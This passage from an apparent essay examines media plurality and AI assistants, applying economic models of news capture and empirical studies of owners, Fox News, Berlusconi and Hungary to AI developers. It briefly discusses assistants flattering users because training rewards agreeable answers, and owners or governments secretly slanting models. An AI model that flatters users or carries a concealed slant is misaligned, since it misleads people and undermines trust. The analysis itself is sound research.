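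These measures all start from markets, whereas the economist Andrea Prat starts from voters. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make people vote in ways they would not if reporting were unbiased. Prat's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, uses the example of an imaginary country of 20 million people. Ten million of them get all their news from one television channel, TV1. Five million divide their time equally between a second channel, TV2, and a newspaper. The other five million divide theirs equally among TV2 and three further sources.

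If two channels, TV1 and TV2, each reach half the population, audience figures make them look equally powerful. Prat instead measures the fraction of each person's news time that goes to a channel, then averages it over the population to get the channel's attention share. If TV1's viewers watch nothing else, its attention share is 50%. If half of TV2's viewers give it half their news time and the rest give it a quarter, its share is 12.5% + 6.25% = 18.75%. If a fraction *m* of voters are naive and each follows one of her sources at random, a source with attention share *A* can swing at most *m* × *A* of the vote. With a quarter of voters naive, TV1 could swing up to 12.5%.

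This measure is deliberately an upper bound. In a short explanation for the World Economic Forum (2014), Prat says it estimates how much an owner could influence voting if he wanted only to favour one party and his audience believed everything it was told. Kennedy and Prat (2019) applied the method to a survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries, assuming that people divide their time equally among the sources they name. In every country, at least one organisation had 8% or more of attention, according to Columbia Business School's *Who Controls Votes*. Older people, low earners and people without a degree tended to use fewer sources, so other sources would be less likely to contradict what an owner told them.

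By this measure, ChatGPT has little power over news, despite its dominance among chatbots. In Ofcom's survey, 13% of British adults used it for news. If each of them also used four other sources and gave all five equal time, ChatGPT's attention share would be 2.6%. Its share is probably much higher on personal and moral questions, but a survey of news habits does not measure that. The measure also treats an hour of conversation with an assistant as equal to an hour of television, because evidence is lacking on how much influence each has per hour.

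### Who owns the news, and whom AI cites

Assistants also affect plurality among news outlets by choosing which ones to cite. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It uses ownership records for 9,761 digital news outlets from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, along with Similarweb's traffic estimates, to calculate concentration for 77 countries, while the largest earlier comparison covered 30.

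In the 42 countries with the best data, the median HHI was 1,715, the same as if 5.8 owners had equal shares, and the largest owner typically had 29% of the traffic. Grouping outlets by owner raised the index by a median factor of 1.3 because it combines the shares of outlets that have the same owner. Grouping assistants by developer raises the index for the same reason.

The choice of measure can change which of two countries appears more concentrated. Britain has 215 identified owners and an index of 1,877, because the BBC has 40% of the traffic. Türkiye has only 26 owners but a lower index, 1,360. Carragher and Carley's version of the Noam index divides these figures by the square root of the number of owners, which reverses the order, giving about 128 for Britain and 267 for Türkiye. Neither calculation accounts for the BBC's duty of impartiality or how freely any owner can criticise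 the government.

Owners seem to have more influence on journalists' work where media ownership is more concentrated. Carragher and Carley compared their concentration figures with a survey in which journalists in 55 countries rated how much owners influenced their work. The correlation was 0.318 with the HHI and 0.359 with the largest owner's share alone. Average income, internet access and population did not explain the link. When they measured concentration by outlet rather than by owner, they found no significant relationship with owner influence. The correlations are moderate and do not establish that concentration causes the influence, since some governments may encourage both. They also found no measurable link between concentration and the public's trust in news.

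The AI data came from Ahrefs, a marketing-data company, and covered which sites ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) cite when they answer common search questions. In the median country, citations were more concentrated than traffic for all five systems, by a factor of 1.23 for Grok, 1.35 for ChatGPT and 2.08 for Gemini. When outlets were grouped by owner, the factors ranged from 1.11 to 1.79. A smaller dataset of real users' questions showed the same pattern. Some of this extra concentration is probably unavoidable, because AI systems cite only a few sources per answer, so an outlet that is always the tenth-best match for a question may never appear.

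The systems also tended to favour the same outlets. The median correlation between two systems' rankings of outlets was 0.65. Popularity alone would produce a correlation of about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51), since each system's ranking had a correlation of about 0.51 with the outlets' ranking by traffic. The systems may use similar search indexes or prefer sites that are easy for machines to read. Part of the agreement could also come from the test, since the questions for all five systems came from the same collection, which would favour outlets that cover those subjects. Agreement about sources does not establish that separately trained models make the same mistakes.

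Carragher and Carley compare the possible effect of AI with that of a large merger. On 6 October 2026, Paramount Skydance acquired Warner Bros. Discovery for over $110 billion, bringing CBS News and CNN under one owner. They estimate that this raised the concentration of US online news by 9.9%. If all unpaid search traffic passed through AI Overviews and readers' attention followed the citations, they estimate that concentration would rise by 33.3% in the United States and by 26.3% in the median country.

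The comparison is between a real merger and an extreme hypothetical. Because the HHI is a sum of squares, a partial shift to AI Overviews would raise it by no more than a proportional amount, so AI Overviews would have to handle at least 30% of search traffic to raise it as much as the merger does. Readers would also have to visit the outlets that the summaries cite, and Carragher and Carley themselves report that people click only about one AI citation in twenty. Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, reports that AI systems still send websites only a small share of their visitors. The ownership data also cover only 28.8% of news sites, though these account for 70.1% of news traffic, and poorly covered countries may look more concentrated than they are.

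The language of a question can matter as much as the choice of assistant. In the dataset of real users' questions, state-controlled media received 16.7% of the citations to a country's outlets when people asked in that country's language, and 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. The assistants cited state outlets about as often as the outlets' traffic would predict, but cited commercial outlets of similar size only 61% as often as predicted. Someone who asks in Russian may therefore see many citations to state media, even if no developer intended it.

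### Ten assistants on Hungary

The Hungarian edition of the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map*, published in August 2026, seems at first to contradict these findings. Researchers asked ten assistants 20 questions about Hungary, in English and Hungarian and in thousands of phrasings, and archived about 320,000 answers. In the sample they analysed, the largest share of citations, 4.7%, went to the European Union's institutions, whose websites were counted as one source. Reuters had 3.7%, and Telex, the most cited Hungarian newsroom, had 2.4%. Almost three-quarters of citations went to 1,791 sources outside the top 15.

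Carragher and Carley compare a country's news outlets with one another, whereas the Hungarian study also counts Wikipedia, ministries and town halls, and has no traffic figures for comparison. Its overall percentages pool the ten assistants. If one assistant cited only Reuters and another only Telex, the pooled figures would show two equal sources, although each user saw only one. Carragher and Carley avoid this by calculating a separate index for each system.

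Individually, some of the assistants draw on a much narrower range of sources. ChatGPT took 30.7% of its citations from EU institutions and Reuters, and used 138 different sources. Mistral's assistant named 518, though it provided links for only 12.1% of its citations. The Russian state news agency TASS ranked third among DeepSeek's sources. In Romania, too, the Media and Journalism Research Center found that each system had its own mix of sources. But an assistant's mix may differ between countries. In a German study of 675 queries, which EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* summarises, ChatGPT relied mainly on journalism, while Claude and Gemini relied more on government and civil society sources.

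Someone who consults two assistants about Hungary will therefore often see different sources, which somewhat supports having several developers. But switching assistants does not remove the effect of language. Hungarian-language newsrooms supplied 20.3% of citations when the researchers asked in Hungarian and 3.7% when they asked in English. Foreign journalists and officials who ask in English will mostly see citations to international institutions, news agencies and a few English-language local titles.

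The assistants agreed more closely about which sources to distrust. All ten advised caution about the public broadcaster and the news site Origo. Their warnings about Hungarian media mostly concerned ownership, state advertising and political alignment, and only 16.1% of them included a link or citation. The warnings may have been well founded when the underlying reporting appeared. But Hungary's government changed in April 2026, and public broadcasting has changed since, so some of the warnings describe arrangements that no longer exist. A reader who asks a second assistant may well get the same outdated warning.

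## Why several owners are harder to capture than one

Counting owners is useful only if having more of them makes capture harder. Besley and Prat (2005) showed in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* that a government cannot bribe five newspapers for a fifth of the price each, so the total price rises with every independent owner. Their result depends on several assumptions, some of which fit AI badly.

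### The price of silence

Suppose a government has done something that would lose it the next election if voters found out, and every newspaper has proof. Because readers want the story, a paper that prints it alone earns an extra, say, 10 million. If several papers print it, they split the 10 million equally. Staying in office is worth 45 million to the government. The government privately offers each paper money not to print the story, and each paper then decides whether to print it. If even one paper prints it, all voters learn the truth.

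With five papers, each would earn only 2 if they all printed. If the government offered each paper 3 to stay silent, a paper that expected the other four to accept could refuse, print alone and earn 10. The government must therefore offer 10 to every paper, or 50 in total, which is more than staying in office is worth. If there were only four papers, silencing them would cost 40, and the government would buy them all. Buying only some of the papers would not help, because a single report informs everyone. Capture is therefore worthwhile when the number of owners multiplied by the value of publishing alone is less than the value of suppression.

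The cost of capture depends on the number of owners, not titles. Suppose two mergers leave the five papers with three owners. Each owner would want a bribe of at least 10, because it could earn that much by running the story in its own titles while the other owners stayed silent. Three bribes cost 30, so the mergers can make capture affordable even though no newspaper closes.

Governments sometimes pay in cash. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, according to records that Besley and Prat cite, media bribes were about a hundred times larger than those for judges and politicians. More often they do favours for an owner's other businesses. Until 2003 the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's three leading newspapers, and it stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports and from spending on roads. The harder such favours are to deliver, the more capture costs. If an owner receives only half the value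 of what the government gives up, each bribe costs 20, and bribing even three owners costs 60. Besley and Prat therefore expect state-owned outlets to be the cheapest to influence and outlets with many shareholders the most expensive. They also expect foreign owners to be more independent.

A government can also reward outlets with access, such as an exclusive interview with the prime minister. Having many outlets makes this less effective too, because an interview shared among twenty outlets is worth little to any of them.

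In *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) illustrate the theory with the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. In 1971 the Nixon administration obtained a court order that stopped the New York Times from printing them. Three television networks turned the documents down, but the Washington Post published them. The order had made the story more valuable to the Post, which until then had been rewriting the Times's reports. The government's lawyer later told the Supreme Court that trying to block what had already appeared was "useless".

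Gentzkow and Shapiro also give a simpler reason why having several owners helps: the owners differ. One may care more about public service than another, or have less to lose from offending a minister. If each of five owners has a 30% chance of refusing to cooperate, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If all five have the same interests and react the same way, that chance stays at 30%.

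### Loyal readers and weak newsrooms

These calculations assume that readers will switch to whichever paper has the story. Besley and Prat also consider readers who never look beyond their usual paper. If nobody switches, the government needs to keep the story from only half the voters. With ten equal papers it has to silence five, each of which would earn 1 from its own readers, so the total is 5. With a hundred papers it has to silence fifty at 0.1 each, and the total is still 5, so the number of owners no longer affects the price. If half the readers switch, the price is 30 when there are five papers, and it takes nine papers to push it above 45.

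Newsrooms also differ in what they can find out. In another version of the model, papers choose how much to spend on reporting, and some scandals are harder to uncover than others. A government that can afford four bribes will bury any story that no more than four papers have. Five owners therefore protect the public only from scandals that all five papers uncover, including the one with the weakest newsroom. That paper has less reason to invest in reporting than the other four, because they can each hope for a bribe of 10, while it can expect only a fifth of the audience for a story that everyone prints.

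### Crowding together and catering to readers

Even owners whom nobody has bribed may offer little variety. In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner showed that rival radio stations can all end up broadcasting the same thing. Suppose a town has three stations, 780 people who will listen only to music, and 220 who will listen only to political talk. If all three stations play music, each gets 260 listeners. A station that switched to talk would get only 220, so none switches, and the people who want talk have nothing to listen to. A company that owned all three stations would gain nothing from a second music station, which would only take listeners from its first. It would put talk on one of the others and reach all 1,000 people.

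More competition eventually solves the problem. A fourth rival would choose talk, because a quarter of the music audience is only 195 people. It can take more rivals when there are more tastes to serve. In the worked table *Distribution of Channels Hypothetical*, a million viewers want sitcoms and 250,000 want action films, and no rival channel serves the action fans until there are seven channels. Steiner's case for the single owner also fails under some assumptions. *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets* (Beebe, 1977) offers counterexamples, and one is easy to construct here. If people who prefer talk will listen to music when nothing else is on, a single owner can reach the whole town with one music station and has no reason to offer talk.

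The same reasoning applies to political opinions. Three rival channels may all address the moderate majority, while one company that owns three channels gives one to dissenters. But a government can silence all of the company's channels with one deal, whereas it would have to bribe the three rivals separately, even if they all sound alike.

Steiner's result comes from a shortage of channels, and AI has almost no such shortage. One assistant can give two people different answers at the same moment, so a developer can serve a small group without giving up a large one. The assistant can also tell each person what they want to hear, and markets may reward that.

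In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed but dislike blatant distortion. Newspapers in their model omit some facts but never invent any. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one paper can report that 200,000 more people are out of work and quote a gloomy economist, while another can call the rise slight and quote an optimistic one.

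When readers share the same bias, competition makes news cheaper but no more accurate. Suppose opinions about the economy lie on a scale where 0 is what the data show, and all readers believe the answer is 4. If they care equally about confirmation and accuracy, they will like a report of 2 best. A monopolist prints 2 and charges as much as readers will pay. Two rivals charge less but also print 2, because a paper that moved closer to 0 would lose its readers.

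When readers disagree, competition can make each paper worse. If readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a monopolist aims at the middle, but two rivals aim at −1.5 and 1.5, further out than any reader. Papers that resemble each other have to compete on price, so both gain by moving apart. In this example, the price each can charge equals the distance between them, which is 3 at these positions and would be only 2 at −1 and 1. A paper that moves outward also loses some readers in the middle, and at 1.5 or −1.5 this loss cancels the gain from a higher price.

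Someone who reads two newspapers with opposite slants can recover all the facts, since each prints what the other omits. If both lean the same way, the reader learns only what the less slanted one prints. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers improve accuracy more than competition does. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson found in *Competition and Ideological Diversity* (2014) that American newspapers of the early twentieth century used politics to set themselves apart from their rivals.

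Gentzkow and Shapiro think the effect of competition depends on why people prefer agreeable news. People who want entertainment will not mind hearing that their favourite commentator left something out, but people who believe the agreeable source is more accurate will, and this gives its rivals a reason to expose its omissions. When congressmen, most of them Republicans, were accused of taking bribes in the Crédit Mobilier affair of the 1870s, Republican newspapers at first called the accusations lies. They eventually printed as many of the key facts as Democratic papers did, presumably because their readers were going to hear them anyway.

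A rival also lets readers see what a newspaper has missed. When a town has only one paper, readers cannot tell if it misses a story, so the owner can cut reporters without losing reputation. The rival need not compete for the same customers. Few people choose between the Boston Globe and the Los Angeles Times, but readers of one often hear what the other has reported. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore reject the Herfindahl-Hirschman index as a measure of this kind of competition, since a tiny outlet can break a story that everyone else repeats. When it looked as if the New York Times might not print the Pentagon Papers, its executive editor threatened to run them in the Vineyard Gazette, a very small paper that he owned. Gentzkow and Shapiro are less confident that competition corrects subtle spin, which is harder to expose than a missing fact.

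### Which assumptions hold for AI developers

In Besley and Prat's model, newspapers have proof that convinces everyone. Rivals can rarely publish comparable proof that an AI model's values are slanted. If one assistant treats low taxes as the sensible default and another treats generous public services that way, neither has shown that the other is slanted. Some kinds of capture do leave proof. The instruction that users found in Grok's reasoning in February 2025 was as easy to verify as a leaked memo, and anyone can reproduce a refusal. The theory fits these cases much better than it fits a consistent difference in emphasis.

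A government can also capture developers one by one, because an assistant answers one person at a time. In the model, silencing four newspapers is useless if a fifth prints the story, whereas four slanted assistants would still influence their own users even if a fifth were balanced. If a slant is worth 45 when it reaches every user, capturing an assistant with 60% of users is worth about 27, whatever the other developers do. The government has to pay that developer only what it would lose from users who noticed and left. Having more developers still limits how many people each deal can reach, and it means more secret deals, any of which might leak.

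Bribes to newspapers have to be large because a paper that refuses can expect to gain many readers. A developer that refuses can expect to gain much less if users seldom notice a slant and tend to stay with the assistant they have. If the reward for refusing falls from 10 to 1, a government willing to spend just under 45 can bribe 44 developers. Where users like the slant, a developer that refuses may even lose customers.

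The closest parallel to AI assistants may be the case in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model where all readers share one belief. Developers train assistants on people's choices between answers, so if people everywhere prefer to hear that they are right, every developer, including the newest, has the same reason to flatter them. The model's other prediction, that rivals move to opposite extremes, seems less likely for free assistants, because Mullainathan and Shleifer call price competition a key assumption and companies that charge nothing have no price competition to avoid. Consulting two sources may also help less with free assistants than with newspapers, because a newspaper picks a side before it knows who is reading, while two assistants that adapt to the same person may leave out the same facts.

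Bribery is only one way a government can put pressure on companies. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that a threat can in principle deter any number of outlets, because if the punishment is severe enough, nobody defies the government and it never has to carry the punishment out. A state that controls something all developers need, such as advanced chips, operating licences or large public contracts, could use one rule to threaten fifty developers about as easily as five.

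Threatening an owner works only if the threat is severe enough. In 1972, after the Washington Post's first Watergate stories, Nixon told aides that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences. Of more than thirty Florida stations due for renewal in the next cycle, only the Post's two faced a challenge, although Gentzkow and Shapiro note that no direct evidence connects the challenges to Nixon. The Post kept reporting, but it might have behaved differently if it had needed a licence to print.

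Bargains are not really separate, either, when developers depend on the same suppliers. If five developers rent their computers from two cloud companies, a government that can pressure those two companies may need only two deals. A developer that also sells advertising or phones is in much the same position as Fiat's newspapers, because the government has more favours to offer its owner.

Open weights make AI a little more like the press, because a developer can't take back a released model as part of a later deal, just as a newspaper can't take back a printed story. Anyone can also run the released model beside the developer's newer ones and publish the differences.

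An organisation that publishes that comparison is probably more like the newspaper that breaks the story than a rival developer is. Its audit is public, others can repeat it, and it can win the organisation attention. To keep a slant secret, a government or an owner would have to silence everyone able to demonstrate it, so Besley and Prat's arithmetic applies almost unchanged. Rival developers help mainly by supplying models to compare. But if only two or three organisations can afford such tests, silencing them may be cheap, however many developers there are.

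## What studies of news ownership have found

Economists and political scientists have tested much of this theory on newspapers and broadcasters. Their main difficulty is separating the owner's influence from the audience's. A conservative paper in a conservative town may reflect its owner's politics, its readers' politics or both. The most informative studies therefore follow an outlet through a change of owner, or compare places that got a new channel at different times for reasons unrelated to politics.

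### Whether owners change the news

American local television suits the first approach because three companies, Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray, bought 231 stations between 2010 and 2020. Sinclair has a conservative reputation and requires its stations to broadcast centrally produced segments. In September 2017 it bought ten stations with their own news programmes from a smaller group. Relative to rival stations in the same cities, the ten then increased the share of their coverage given to national politics by about three percentage points, or roughly a quarter, and covered local politics less. Their wording also moved towards that of Republicans in Congress, by about the typical gap between a station and the average. Changing local tastes are unlikely to explain these shifts, because rival stations would have responded to them too.

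Cost probably explains part of the change. Every Sinclair station can run the same report on Washington, but a report on a city council is useful in only one city. The ten stations also gave more time to scandals involving Donald Trump, which a purely partisan owner might have played down.

In *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi (2026) asked whether other large owners behave like Sinclair. They used transcripts of nearly all local newscasts in the United States and again compared each purchased station with its local rivals. The table gives results from an earlier version of the paper (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024). The first two columns show the change in mentions per newscast as a percentage of the average for all stations.

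| Buyer | Mentions of local mayors | Mentions of state legislators | Advertising time in local news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinclair | −33% | −42% | +6% |
| Nexstar | +35% | +39% | +4% |
| Gray | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

Owners evidently affect a station's news, but you cannot predict how just from knowing that the owner is a large chain. Someone who studied only Sinclair would conclude that chains neglect local politics, the opposite of what they would conclude from studying only Nexstar.

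Viewers barely reacted to either company. Martin and colleagues could rule out a fall of more than about 2.7% in the ratings of the stations Sinclair acquired. The presenters and the rest of the schedule stayed the same, so many viewers may not have known that their station had a new owner. An owner who loses no viewers by changing the news has little commercial reason to avoid changing it.

The purchases also had no detectable effect on how much people knew about their representatives in Congress. Federal rules generally stop a company from owning more than one of a city's four most watched stations, so most residents were watching a station that had not been bought. Purchases of stations with a larger share of the local news audience affected knowledge more. Martin and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to argue for looser ownership rules, and expect chains to have more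 power over newspapers, which often have no local rival.

Newspapers seem to follow their readers' politics much more closely than their owners'. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant*, scored 433 American dailies by comparing their wording in 2005 with that of members of Congress. Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times that year and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats used the terms 35 and 195 times respectively. A paper scored as closer to the Republicans if its news pages favoured "death tax" and other phrases common among Republicans. Among papers in the same state, readers' politics explained 22% of the variation in slant. Ownership explained 4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and owners' political donations did not predict their papers' slant.

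Newspapers have a strong financial reason to match their readers' politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that a paper would lose 18% of its variable profit (revenue minus the costs that rise with each copy sold) by moving one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant. The average paper was close to its most profitable slant. To check whether slant was instead shaping readers' politics, the researchers used local church attendance, which predicts how a place votes but which newspapers hardly affect. They still found that slant followed readers' politics.

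These results don't rule out influence by owners. The 4% figure is imprecise, and the true share could be as high as about 13%. The index also averages a year of coverage on many subjects, so an owner could interfere in a few stories without changing it much. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite research that found newspapers covered the Telecommunications Act of 1996 more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. Because the index measures partisan wording, it would also mostly miss a shift in coverage from city councils to Washington.

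Newspapers owned by the same company do not necessarily agree with one another, either. In *Viewpoint Diversity and Media Consolidation* (2009), Ho and Quinn collected more than 1,600 positions that 25 leading newspapers took in editorials on divided Supreme Court decisions between 1988 and 2004. The justices had voted on the same cases, so Ho and Quinn could place newspapers and justices on one scale from liberal to conservative and check whether a newspaper moved after a merger.

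Ho and Quinn studied five newspaper mergers and acquisitions and found no sign in three of them that the papers' views converged. The New York Times and the Boston Globe had indistinguishable views before the Times's parent company bought the Globe, but the Globe was noticeably more centrist afterwards. In Atlanta, the views of the Journal and the Constitution grew further apart while the papers had one owner but two editorial boards. Readers there lost a distinct viewpoint only when the boards later merged and the combined paper took positions between the two.

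Five mergers are a small sample, and an owner under pressure from a government would interfere with other coverage before editorials about court cases. Even if two newspapers with the same owner disagree freely, a government can still silence both through that owner.

### Fox News and the vote

The best evidence that slanted news changes votes comes from Fox News, the conservative cable channel that Rupert Murdoch launched in October 1996. Cable companies added it town by town, depending largely on when they signed a contract and whether they had a channel free. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns, some with Fox and some without. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns that had Fox. Those towns had shown no such difference in elections before the channel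 existed. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox won Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide, probably enough to decide the close election of 2000.

Most people in those towns did not watch Fox, so a gain of half a percentage point implies that the channel persuaded a larger share of those who did. Suppose that in a town of 100 voters, Fox's arrival adds half a Republican vote, and six people who would not otherwise have voted Republican watch it at least occasionally. Fox has then persuaded about 8% of those six. If only two of them watch for at least half an hour at a time, and they account for the whole change, it has persuaded 25% of those two. DellaVigna and Kaplan got 3% to 8% with a loose definition of a viewer and 11% to 28% with a strict one. Some of the extra votes came from people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

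The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels. This fits the idea that alternatives weaken an owner's influence, though such towns may differ in other ways.

Later researchers found an error in the data. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) report in *Bias in Cable News* that nearly 40% of the places in the comparison group actually had Fox in 2000. With better records, the estimated effect is smaller but still positive, at between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

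Martin and Yurukoglu also used another test that works even when every town has the channel. People watch a channel more if it has a low number, such as 25 instead of 65, and the number Fox received depended largely on which slots were free when a cable company added it. Places where Fox had a low number had not been more Republican in 1996, and satellite subscribers there, whose channels had different numbers, did not watch more Fox than satellite subscribers elsewhere. A lower number added about two and a half minutes of Fox viewing a week, which raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among the people whose viewing it changed. The equivalent estimate for MSNBC, which moved to the left after 2006, was close to zero but imprecise.

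From these results they built a model of how viewers choose channels and how their opinions then change. It implies that without Fox the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The last figure is very large for a presidential election. These estimates come from a simulation, which assumes that what holds for a few extra minutes of viewing also holds for people who watch every evening. But it is plausible that the effect grew, since over those years the channel gained viewers and became more conservative.

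The model also implies that Fox was much more conservative than would have maximized its audience. The average newspaper, by contrast, was close to its most profitable slant. Murdoch may have given up viewers for political influence, although a channel can also have commercial reasons to prefer a smaller, more devoted audience. The model further implies that if the cable news channels had fewer owners, their potential influence on elections would be substantially larger.

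Research on later elections has reached similar conclusions. In *From viewers to voters*, Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024) concluded that between 2000 and 2020 Fox moved Americans' ideology and party loyalties to the right, which helped Republican candidates at several levels of government. Arceneaux, Dunaway and colleagues argue that Fox changed Congress more by influencing candidates for the House of Representatives than by persuading the public. If so, vote shares alone understate an owner's power, because politicians may change their behaviour when they merely believe that a channel can hurt them.

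### Berlusconi's television

Silvio Berlusconi built Italy's largest private television company, Mediaset, before he entered politics and became prime minister. Its signal reached some towns before 1985 and the rest by 1990. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, found that people with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first ran in 1994. The difference was about one percentage point and lasted for five elections, although these people had received Mediaset only a few years before everyone else.

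The early programmes were entertainment, so they cannot have won votes by slanting the news. The effect came mainly from heavy viewers, especially the very young and the elderly. People who had watched as children were less civic-minded as adults and did worse on measures of cognitive sophistication. Durante and colleagues think this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populism. If they are right, a media company can change a country's politics without broadcasting political content and without its owner intending to.

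As prime minister, Berlusconi also gained influence over the public broadcaster. Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso (2015) calculate that he controlled six of Italy's seven national channels for a total of ten years between 1994 and 2011. Counting the channels would not have revealed this concentration of control.

Italian viewers responded more than viewers of American local news did. Durante and Knight (2012), in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, found that after public television moved to the right, some left-wing viewers switched from the main public channel to another that the left still controlled. Right-leaning viewers began to watch more public television, which was still to the left of Berlusconi's own channels. This switching offset only part of the shift in what people saw. The change was probably easier to notice than the sale of a local station, because everybody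 knew who the prime minister was. Viewers on the left also had a familiar channel to switch to.

More channels seem to have weakened Berlusconi's influence further. Italian regions switched from analogue to digital television on different dates, and each switch gave households many more free channels. Barone and colleagues used these dates to test whether people had voted for him partly because of what they saw on television, and found that support for his coalition fell after the switch.

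### Whether more owners bring better news

Several studies support Peter Steiner's suggestion that a single owner may offer more variety than competing owners. After the Telecommunications Act of 1996 let companies own more radio stations in the same city, mergers reduced the number of owners. The economists Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel found that this consolidation increased the number of formats, such as country music or talk, relative to the number of stations. Concentrated ownership also did not reduce the variety of subjects that American newspapers assigned reporters to cover. In Sweden, a comparison of 130 newspapers with politicians' speeches in parliament showed that papers belonging to chains presented a wider range of political views than independently owned papers.

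These results concern different kinds of variety. A company that owns two music stations gains by making them different, but it has no similar incentive to let either one investigate the company. The Swedish result is about internal pluralism, which chains may provide because they can afford larger newsrooms.

The evidence for competition is better on party politics. Gentzkow and colleagues found that American households in the early twentieth century preferred newspapers that shared their views, and that two papers with the same politics competed more directly for readers than two with different politics. A second paper in a Republican town could therefore do well by being Democratic. Competition can also encourage specialisation. When the New York Times expanded into other cities, local papers concentrated more on local news.

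But more newspapers can also mean less reporting. Julia Cagé studied French local papers from 1944 to 2014, comparing areas where a new paper opened with similar areas where none did. Where one opened, the total number of journalists in the area fell, papers published fewer articles, and turnout in local elections declined. This is probably because the papers split roughly the same readers and revenue, while each still had to pay for its own newsroom. The harm was greatest where the population was homogeneous, and small where it was more diverse. A second paper adds little for readers with similar tastes, but in a divided town it can serve people the first neglected.

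Turnout is an imperfect measure of the quality of news. Earlier studies that DellaVigna and Kaplan review found that the arrival of television lowered turnout and that of radio raised it. Fox News also raised it. Still, the French results count against the assumption that each additional outlet must leave the public better informed.

### Capture in Hungary

Hungary shows how a government can capture much of a country's media without closing most of it. After Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010, businessmen close to his party bought newspapers, websites and broadcasters. Readers could still choose among hundreds of titles after the owners of more than 400 outlets gave them to a single foundation in 2018. The government exempted that transfer from review by the competition authority.

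The economists Adam Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs studied the exchange of favours behind this system. They found that the state, a large advertiser, directed its spending to outlets with politically connected owners, which in turn reported less on government corruption. An ordinary advertiser might also prefer a popular pro-government newspaper, so they looked at what happened when ownership or loyalties suddenly changed. In 2015, for example, the media owner Lajos Simicska fell out with Orbán. The state moved its advertising away from his outlets, and they began to report more on corruption. Their readers had not suddenly changed, so commercial motives can hardly explain either shift. Szeidl and Szucs conclude that owners' politics and the exchange of favours both affected coverage.

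These payments resemble the bribes in Besley and Prat's model, except that they came from public money and looked like ordinary business. But Gentzkow and Shapiro found no sign that American newspapers leaned towards the party of their state's governor, though they caution that their results may not hold where the press has less legal protection. Capture therefore seems to depend at least as much on what a government can offer or threaten as on the number of newspapers.

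Orbán's hold on Hungary's media was also incomplete. Independent newsrooms continued to publish, including Telex, which journalists founded in 2020 after leaving another news site. Hungary's government changed in April 2026, so his hold on the media did not keep him in office, but that doesn't establish that the surviving newsrooms caused the change.

### From stations to assistants

The television research gives reason to doubt that users will leave a developer that slants its model. Viewers of local news kept watching when the owner changed but the presenters stayed, and a developer can similarly retrain a model without changing the app's name or tone. Italian viewers switched channels when the political change was public and another channel suited them. Users of AI assistants also seem to need both a public grievance and a rival they already know before they switch.

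The newspaper research is more reassuring, but its central result may not apply to AI. Of the 433 newspapers, all but four national titles, such as USA Today, had a local market whose politics they could match. A national assistant has users of every political persuasion, and no single slant suits them all. Its developer can keep it politically bland or adapt it to each user, and either would limit how far an owner could push everyone in one direction. But Fox's positioning and Musk's interventions at xAI suggest that owners do not always maximise their audience.

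Findings about Fox News don't apply directly to AI. Fox viewers choose to hear about politics, often for hours a week and for years, whereas few conversations with an assistant involve politics. On the other hand, the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues was too short to detect effects that build up over years. The Mediaset research also suggests that non-political content can eventually have political effects, which an audit of an assistant's answers on elections would miss.

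Atlanta's newspapers are a closer parallel. If a company buys a rival developer and keeps both training teams, users may still get two models with different outlooks. If it moves every product to one model, users lose that variety, as Atlanta's readers lost a viewpoint when the newspapers' editorial boards merged. Keeping the teams apart would not prevent capture, because the owner could still order both to make the same change.

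The French findings raise a problem for anyone who wants many small developers. Training a model costs much the same whether it has a million users or a hundred million, so developers that share the same total revenue may each spend less on work that customers do not see. Small developers would then be more likely to copy a larger rival's model than to train their own.

The research on news supports preventing one owner or government from controlling most of what people use more strongly than it supports increasing the number of developers for its own sake. Owners change content, slanted content changes some votes, and governments have taken control of news markets that had hundreds of titles. The evidence that additional outlets make the news more varied or better is much more mixed, and their effect depends on whether they serve people whom existing outlets neglect.

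## Whether separately trained models make separate mistakes

A small developer that copies a larger rival's model adds little variety to the answers people can get, so counting developers can greatly overstate how many independent answers are available. Researchers have mostly measured the similarity between models on questions with known answers, where they can tell which answers are mistakes. Similarity in values and open-ended writing is harder to score.

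### What five opinions are worth

Suppose five models estimate the same quantity. If their errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and averaging them cancels much of the error. If the models tend to err in the same direction, less of it cancels.

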